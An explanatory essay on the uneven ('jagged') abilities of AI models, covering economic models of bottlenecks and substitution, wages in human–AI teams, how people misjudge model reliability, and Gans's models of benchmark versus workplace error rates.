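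Repeated attempts work only if checking them is quick and reliable. A computer can check formal proofs with no human effort, but if a mathematician needed ten minutes to reject each bad proof, 5,000 attempts would take more than 800 hours to check. More attempts also won't help if the model has no chance of completing one of the ten steps. Unreliability therefore does little harm in this kind of work, but a missing ability can still stop it. A weakness at a task the proof doesn't involve, such as counting eggs in a photograph, doesn't matter.

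In *On Jaggedness*, Dominic Coey separates this kind of work from work where one failure is catastrophic. He thinks the distinction partly explains why people disagree so much about AI. People who judge AI by its worst results see slow progress because every model still makes basic mistakes, while people who judge it by its best results see continuous improvement. He warns that the worst case is a lagging indicator, because by the time a very uneven AI matches people at its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them on average. He even suggests that an AI might reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904 and still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

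One success may be enough for an attacker too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones argues that weak links delay AI's large economic benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Someone misusing a model that is superhuman at software needs to break only one link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory, so the model's weaknesses at other work don't protect anyone.

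### Plenty of one thing and too little of another

Many jobs fall between work that fails at its weakest step and work that needs only one success. In these jobs, plenty of one input partly makes up for a lack of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since no number of left shoes replaces a right one. Two equally good brands of petrol have an infinite elasticity, because a driver can use either.

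A standard formula for output Y from two equally important inputs, X and Z, is

Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1, and then increase X while Z stays the same.

| σ | Output with 100 times as much X | Output with unlimited X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited |

(At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, and output is the square root of XZ.) When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and at σ = 0.3 a hundredfold increase in the other input brings output almost to that limit.

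Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole American economy, with σ = 0.3 between tasks. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Even infinite productivity at that work would raise GDP by only a little under a fifth. If AI did 95% of all tasks infinitely well but could never do the other 5%, output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level. Growth would eventually slow to the pace at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

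These results depend heavily on σ. For cognitive work, GDP rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti support their choice of σ with studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the value for tasks should be even lower, because those studies include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. They also note that computing power has become vastly more abundant, while the share of income that businesses pay for it has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect the share to fall if σ is below 1, because the price then falls faster than the quantity rises.

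Jones and Tonetti also model AI automating research, so that better ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than the old trend would give. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The largest gains come late, but even this model, which economists use to argue for patience, doesn't show that weak links will hold growth back for long.

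The forecasts depend on an uncertain history of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. Based on those estimates, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests counting AI agents as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow quickly. He doubts that we can use measurements from the past 40 years to predict how research will work once AI does much of it.

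*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) works through a version of the first objection. When tasks complement one another, capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data. Automation keeps rising and in the long run reaches every task, provided that more data keeps making machines more productive without limit. That condition may well hold for driving or reading scans, but it is much less certain for what Toner's German scientist learned at the bench, or for customer reactions that a company can observe only after it releases a product.

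Benjamin Jones, speaking to Kellogg Insight, concludes from the bottleneck view that mediocre AI is the kind to worry about. An AI that does a task for a hundredth of the old cost displaces workers but also makes the product very cheap. One that undercuts them by only 2% displaces the same workers while saving customers very little.

### When fixing a weakness raises wages

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) shows that whether people lose when AI gets better at the things it does badly depends on whether a person and an AI can combine half-finished solutions.

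In one model, every problem has two dimensions, each with a difficulty between 0 and 1. Suppose the first is handling the client and the second is technical analysis, and all combinations of difficulty are equally likely. A person or an AI can solve a problem alone only if they have enough skill for both. A person with skills of 0.8 and 0.2 can solve 16% of problems (0.8 × 0.2), while an AI with skills of 0.5 and 0.95 can solve 47.5%.

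Ide and Talamàs compare two kinds of communication. With additive communication, a helper can pass on only a complete solution, so the pair succeeds only if one of them could solve the whole problem alone. The person alone solves 16% of problems and the AI alone solves 47.5%. These shares overlap by 10%, because both can solve problems up to 0.5 in the first dimension and 0.2 in the second, so the pair solves 16 + 47.5 − 10 = 53.5%. With superadditive communication, the two can combine partial solutions. The person handles the client and the AI does the analysis, so they solve 76% (0.8 × 0.95).

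A firm can have AI copies do the work and a person help when they get stuck, or have people do the work and an AI help them. Each request for help takes a fraction c = 0.5 of the helper's working time. If a solved problem is worth 1, a firm can rent a copy of the AI for F, the share of problems the AI solves alone, because copies are plentiful. Competition drives profits to zero, so whatever remains after the rent goes to people as wages.

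If the person is the helper, each AI copy needs help with a share 1 − F of its problems, so one person can support 1 / [c(1 − F)] copies. With Φ for the share of problems the pair solves, the zero-profit wage is

w = (Φ − F) / [c(1 − F)]

If the AI is the helper, the person gets stuck on 84% of problems and uses half a unit of the AI's time on each, which comes to 0.42 of a copy. The wage is then

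w = Φ − 0.42F

People work wherever the wage is higher, as long as it beats the 0.16 they could earn alone. In the next case, the AI's weak skill, handling clients, rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

| | Weak skill 0.5 | Weak skill 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the AI solves alone | 47.5% | 66.5% |
| **Partial solutions combine** | | |
| Problems the pair solves | 76% | 76% |
| Wage if the person helps the AI | **1.09** | **0.57** |
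| Wage if the AI helps the person | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| **Partial solutions don't combine** | | |
| Problems the pair solves | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| Wage if the person helps the AI | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Wage if the AI helps the person | **0.34** | **0.41** |

The improvement lets the AI solve another 19% of problems alone. If partial solutions combine, the pair could already solve all of those problems, so the improvement doesn't expand what the pair can do. But it reduces the share of the AI's requests that the person can help with from 54% to 28%, and the wage falls from 1.09 to 0.57.

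If partial solutions don't combine, the person could solve only four of those 19 percentage points of problems alone, and nobody could solve the other 15, so the pair's output rises by 0.15 per problem. The rent for a copy of the AI rises by 0.19, but each person uses only 0.42 of a copy and so pays 0.08 more. The wage rises by the remaining 0.07, from 0.34 to 0.41. This happens only if the person can use the AI as an adviser. The wage would fall by about half for anyone who had to remain the AI's helper.

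In this model, improving the AI's strong skill never lowers wages. If partial solutions combine and people are good enough at their best skill, wages are highest with an extremely jagged AI that is perfect at what people do badly and useless at what they do well. If partial solutions don't combine and people are weak enough in one dimension, wages are highest with an AI that is perfect at everything. The model assumes that all people have the same skills and that the price of a solution never changes, so it can't show who would lose or what would happen if demand disappeared.

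Ide and Talamàs first posted *The Turing Valley* in 2024 and changed the model considerably in a July 2026 revision. The AI now always tries a problem first, and any problem it passes to the person takes them as long as a new one would. The person's wage is the share of these problems that they solve, or, where solutions combine, that they and the AI solve together.

Suppose there are 100 problems. Both the AI and the person can solve 10, only the AI can solve 40, only the person can solve 30, and neither can solve 20. The AI passes 50 to the person, who solves 30 of them, so the wage is 0.60. Then the AI learns to solve three of the person's 30 and 12 of the 20 that neither could solve. It now passes on only 35, the person solves 27, and the wage rises to 0.77. The wage rises because the AI takes over only three problems the person could solve, while it stops passing on 12 that wasted the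 person's time. If the two could have solved 15 of the original 20 by working together, including those 12, the wage would instead have fallen from 0.90 to 0.86.

This result undermines the common practice of measuring what people contribute by comparing a person and an AI working together with the AI working alone. In the version where solutions don't combine, the person adds 30 solved problems before the improvement and 27 after it, yet the wage goes up. Ide and Talamàs cite a study that gave more than 500 professionals one of 13 models each. Larger models did better alone, but the people using them did hardly any better, so the gap between the AI alone and the AI with a person narrowed. That need not mean the professionals' work was becoming less valuable.

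### How to tell which model fits a job

An experiment could distinguish several of these models by improving two steps of a job, first one at a time and then together. For example, it could raise the quality of each step from 0.5 to 0.8.

| How the steps combine | Neither improved | One improved | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is the average of the steps | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qualities multiply (O-ring) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
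| The weakest step sets the result | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One success is enough | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Improving a second step adds more than improving the first if the qualities of the steps multiply, and less if one success is enough. To test which applies, researchers would have to choose at random which workers get help with which step, because firms tend to buy tools for the steps where they expect the greatest benefit.

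To test the speed limit, researchers would only need to record how long each task takes before and after a firm adopts AI, and whether the whole job gets shorter by the same number of hours. If people spend the saved time on the remaining tasks, researchers would also need to check whether those tasks improve, as expected under the focus mechanism. Gans asks for both kinds of record, and for evidence on whether firms adopt tools in bundles and how they reorganize jobs afterwards. He warns that payroll data can miss these changes, since an engineer's work may change a lot while pay and hours stay the same.

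Spending data can roughly indicate the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of document review falls by 90% and law firms end up spending a smaller share of their budget on it, σ is probably below 1, as it seems to be for computers. If they review so many more documents that the share rises, σ is probably above 1. Analysts would first have to remove the effect of growth in the number of clients.

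To find out whether partial solutions combine, researchers could collect problems that a person and an AI have each failed alone, then let them try together. If they solved some, that would be evidence for superadditive communication, unless a second solo attempt did equally well. Ide and Talamàs note that studies of human–AI teams usually don't separate the two kinds of communication. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI tools "either succeed or they fail" and have been very bad at producing partial progress, which suggests that partial solutions don't yet combine well, at least in mathematics.

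Researchers would have to run such tests on particular tasks, because a single job can contain several of these patterns. For a lawyer looking for a precedent, one useful case is enough, even among a thousand useless ones, but when the same lawyer drafts a contract, one bad clause can ruin the client's deal.

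## What it costs not to know where the weakness lies

A firm can give an AI's weak tasks to people only if it knows which tasks those are. A person's weaknesses are usually easier to find. Lawyers who can't do accounts tend to know it, and a client who has doubts can ask about their qualifications or past work. Human abilities are also correlated closely enough that an employer can learn a good deal from a short interview. People do exaggerate, and some have never noticed what they are bad at, but most avoid the work they would do worst.

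Users of an AI model have fewer clues to where it is weak than they would with a person. It can fail at a task that looks almost identical to one it does well, and the wrong answer sounds as confident as the right one. Bhatia's puzzle network assigned near-certain confidence to the wrong moves it made on the easiest boards.

Models' benchmark scores share a general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds it, along with a much smaller component for being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. The general factor helps a buyer choose between two models, but it is much less useful for deciding which tasks to give the chosen model.

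### How people guess what a model can do

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people infer from a single answer. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

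For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change estimates. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour made people more likely to change their view of the model's ability in chemistry, while a right answer made little difference.

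It is reasonable to expect a person who solves one problem to solve a similar one, but the same expectation often misleads people about AI. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions three friends were playing after they swapped places in a soccer match. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

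Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate that it will, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. They rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 represents someone who uses the model when at least 50% sure of it, and an α of 99 someone who wants to be 99% sure.

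GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). At 99%, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4 got more questions right, which probably made people more confident about the ones it got wrong. But the other seven models scored only slightly higher, between 0.381 and 0.392, and these figures come from 500 pairs of questions with the small language model standing in for people. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was the riskiest model, but better evidence that its greater ability brought no benefit to users who needed to be nearly certain.

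A model can match or beat another on every question and still be less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user gives A only arithmetic but trusts B with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each, A gets 100 right and none wrong, while B gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with A.

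Other experiments have found related mistakes. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what the model chose.

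Mistakes of this kind can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat a failure at something easy for humans as strong evidence that an AI is bad in general. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, answers that were less like what a person would have said, though equally uninformative about the AI's quality, substantially reduced users' trust and later use of the tool. By the same reasoning, someone who sees GPT-6 Astra miscount eggs may decide not to ask it about mathematics.

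People correct these beliefs only slowly with experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants decided whether to hand an AI tasks in grammar, travel and answering questions about pictures. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have lowered it to about 70%. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more of the work. Knowing more about AI in general had no reliable effect on how much they delegated.

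Small misjudgements of an AI's accuracy can change how people work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker whose AI is right 65% of the time. If the worker believes the figure is 70%, delegation lowers the quality of the work in a wider range of situations. If the worker believes it is 60%, harmful delegation decreases, but the worker does more by hand and misses some of the AI's benefit.

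### The experiment with 758 consultants

The best-known evidence of the harm such misjudgements do comes from a 2023 experiment, now several model generations old, that gave the "jagged technological frontier" its name. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and co-authors ran it with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026).

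Each of the 758 consultants first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Of the consultants, 385 worked on tasks that GPT-4 could do. They invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 steps, including listing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release.

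The other 373 worked on a task designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a good deal of human guidance. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
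| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more work and did it 25.1% faster. Those who had done worse on the baseline task gained the most. But on the brand task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right recommendation.

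Their recommendations were also more persuasive, even when they were wrong. The graders who judged persuasiveness did not know the correct answer, and managers usually don't either. A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would have preferred those from the group that was wrong most often.

Training seems to have made people do worse on the brand task, although the difference between trained and untrained GPT-4 users falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). Perhaps the training taught people how to get good output from GPT-4 without teaching them when to distrust it.

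The experiment can't show how often consultants run into tasks outside GPT-4's ability, because it included only one and the researchers deliberately built it that way. Nobody did both sets of tasks, so we also can't tell whether success with the shoes would have made people trust GPT-4 more with the brands. But many of the consultants failed to notice that GPT-4 was wrong, even though they were skilled people doing familiar work, had bonuses at stake, and were free to ignore it.

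Later studies have also found gains. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews studies that found improvements ranging from modest to more than 50%, depending on the task. Other studies have found losses. Dell'Acqua and co-authors cite one in which the stronger law students did worse with AI, and another in which struggling entrepreneurs in Kenya did worse after following its advice. Neither study repeats the brand task with a current model, which might solve it. A proper repeat would therefore need a new task that consultants get right and a 2026 model gets wrong.

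### Why an average hides the gaps

The economist Joshua Gans has a mathematical account of why users encounter more errors than an average suggests. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer follows a random path called Brownian motion, so the answers to two tasks differ more, on average, the further apart they are. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them.

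Let σ² be the variance that the path builds up per unit of distance. If a task lies a distance d from the left end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error of the AI's answer is

σ² × d(X − d) / X

This is zero at both ends of the gap, where the AI knows the answer, and highest in the middle, at σ²X/4. Its average over the gap is σ²X/6, so doubling the gap's length doubles the average error.

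If there are λ known points per unit of distance, the average gap is 1/λ long. Putting that into the formula gives an error of

σ² / (6λ)

A user doesn't pick a gap at random, though. A user arrives with a task, and the task is more likely to fall in a long gap because long gaps cover more of the line. The average length of the gap around a randomly placed task is the average of X² divided by the average of X. When the known points are scattered at random, the average of X² is 2/λ², so the gap around a task averages 2/λ and the expected error is

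σ² / (3λ)

This is twice the first figure. Gans, who sets σ² to 1, gets the same results, 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ).

His example is a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight, so the average span is five metres. But 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A person who feels safe only on spans of under six metres should refuse the bridge because of the weighted average, but would accept it if they knew only the simple one.

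Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans from two and eight metres to one and four, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Similarly, a model that knows twice as many points makes half the error on average, but its worst gaps are as bad as before relative to the rest. Users meet a higher average error than the average across gaps because the points are unevenly spaced, so filling the largest gaps first helps them most. Placing a support in the middle of an eight-metre span reduces the average error 16 times as much as placing one in the middle of a two-metre span. On a benchmark that counted every span equally, a developer would score the same for either.

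Gans also calculates the value of seeing the gaps. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, the value falls in proportion to the expected squared error, and doing without the AI is worth 0. A "blind" user, who has to use the AI for everything or nothing, should adopt it only if its average answer is worth more than 0. Under Gans's formulas, when the blind user exactly breaks even, a user of the same AI who can see the error on each task gains about 0.34 per task by using it on about 62% of them.

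The factor of two is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that known points are scattered at random and that the benchmark samples every gap equally. Some benchmark makers instead keep mainly the questions that models tend to get wrong. The same mathematics would apply to a person who knew scattered facts and guessed the rest, but a person can often tell when they are guessing, and say so.

### When a benchmark and a firm have different tasks

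In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a later version of the paper, Gans (2026) gives a simpler condition that doesn't involve random paths. A firm's losses from errors exceed those on the benchmark exactly when the AI is worst at the tasks the firm uses it for most.

Suppose an AI makes mistakes on 1% of letters, 1% of summaries and 30% of contract reviews. A benchmark that weights the three equally shows an error rate of 10.7%. A firm that spends 70% of its work on contract reviews and splits the rest evenly will meet an error rate of 21.3% (0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.7 × 30). One that spends only 10% on contract reviews will meet 3.9%. In symbols, if uᵢ is the share of the firm's work that consists of task i, bᵢ is the task's weight in the benchmark and eᵢ is the AI's error rate on it, then

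firm's error rate − benchmark's error rate = Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ) × eᵢ

The difference is positive when the firm's extra weight falls mostly on tasks with high error rates. It can also be negative, in which case a poor benchmark score may put off a firm that would have done well with the AI.

Suppose the first firm has 10,000 tasks. Each task it gives to the AI saves $15 of staff time, and each mistake that gets through costs $100. A person can check an answer for $5. If the answer is wrong, the person has to redo the task, which cancels the $15 saving.

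| What the firm does | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Expects the benchmark's error rate to apply | $43,000 gain forecast |
| Uses the AI for everything, unchecked | $63,000 loss |
| Uses it only for letters and summaries | $42,000 gain |
| Uses it for everything and checks the contract reviews | $80,500 gain |

Gans discusses whether a firm should audit its own mix of tasks before it commits. Here the audit would be worth up to $105,000 even if its only effect were that the firm kept contract reviews away from the AI. The audit has to measure how often each task comes up and how often the AI gets it wrong. Gans therefore wants developers to publish results for each category of task, so a firm can apply its own weights.

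In this example, the firm should check only the contract reviews. A $5 check would prevent an average loss of about $30 on a contract review, but only about $1 on a letter or summary. If checking weren't possible, the firm could start using the AI for letters and summaries at once, but should delay using it for contract reviews until its error rate on them fell below 15%.

All this assumes that the checker catches every mistake. If checkers missed more than about a fifth of the mistakes in the contract reviews, the firm would do better to keep that work with people. Checkers could easily miss that many, since GPT-4's help made the consultants' wrong recommendations more persuasive. A second AI model would cost less than a human checker, but it would tend to miss the same mistakes because different models' errors are correlated.

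### Learning where a model fails

One reply is that people find a model's weaknesses by using it. Consultants who did the brand task every week and learned each time whether they were right would presumably stop trusting GPT-4 with it. They would only need to know its weaknesses in their own work. Gans calls this mastery and treats it as gradually learning a map of where the model is reliable.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways, or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. By a standard statistical calculation, a firm needs to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that a model's error rate on one kind of task is below 1%. For 50 kinds of task, that is 15,000 answers. Few firms need that much certainty about every task, but those whose mistakes are expensive do.

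People also stop learning how well AI does the tasks they no longer give it. If a firm gives up on AI for contract reviews after a bad month, it won't notice when a later model is good at them. Gans points out that a real improvement can have no economic effect because it comes in tasks where users have learned not to use AI.

Each new model also makes knowledge of the previous model's weaknesses out of date. On the low reasoning setting, for instance, September's GPT-6 Astra was much more reliable at text-editing tasks than its November successor. Dell'Acqua and co-authors also warn that a new release can bring any given task within AI's ability. Employees change too, but a careful accountant rarely becomes careless within two months.

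A firm can keep part of what it has learned by saving tasks with known answers and running each new model through them overnight. No employer could ask a new recruit to do 15,000 old tasks before starting work. The testing takes little effort when a computer can mark the answers, but when only an expert can judge the work, as with research plans or legal strategy, an expert has to mark everything again after each release.

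A lasting weakness is easier for users to manage than a shifting one. A firm that knows models miscount objects in cluttered pictures can keep a person on that job from one release to the next. If the weakness changes with each release, the firm has to find the new one each time, and until it does, its staff may be checking the wrong work.
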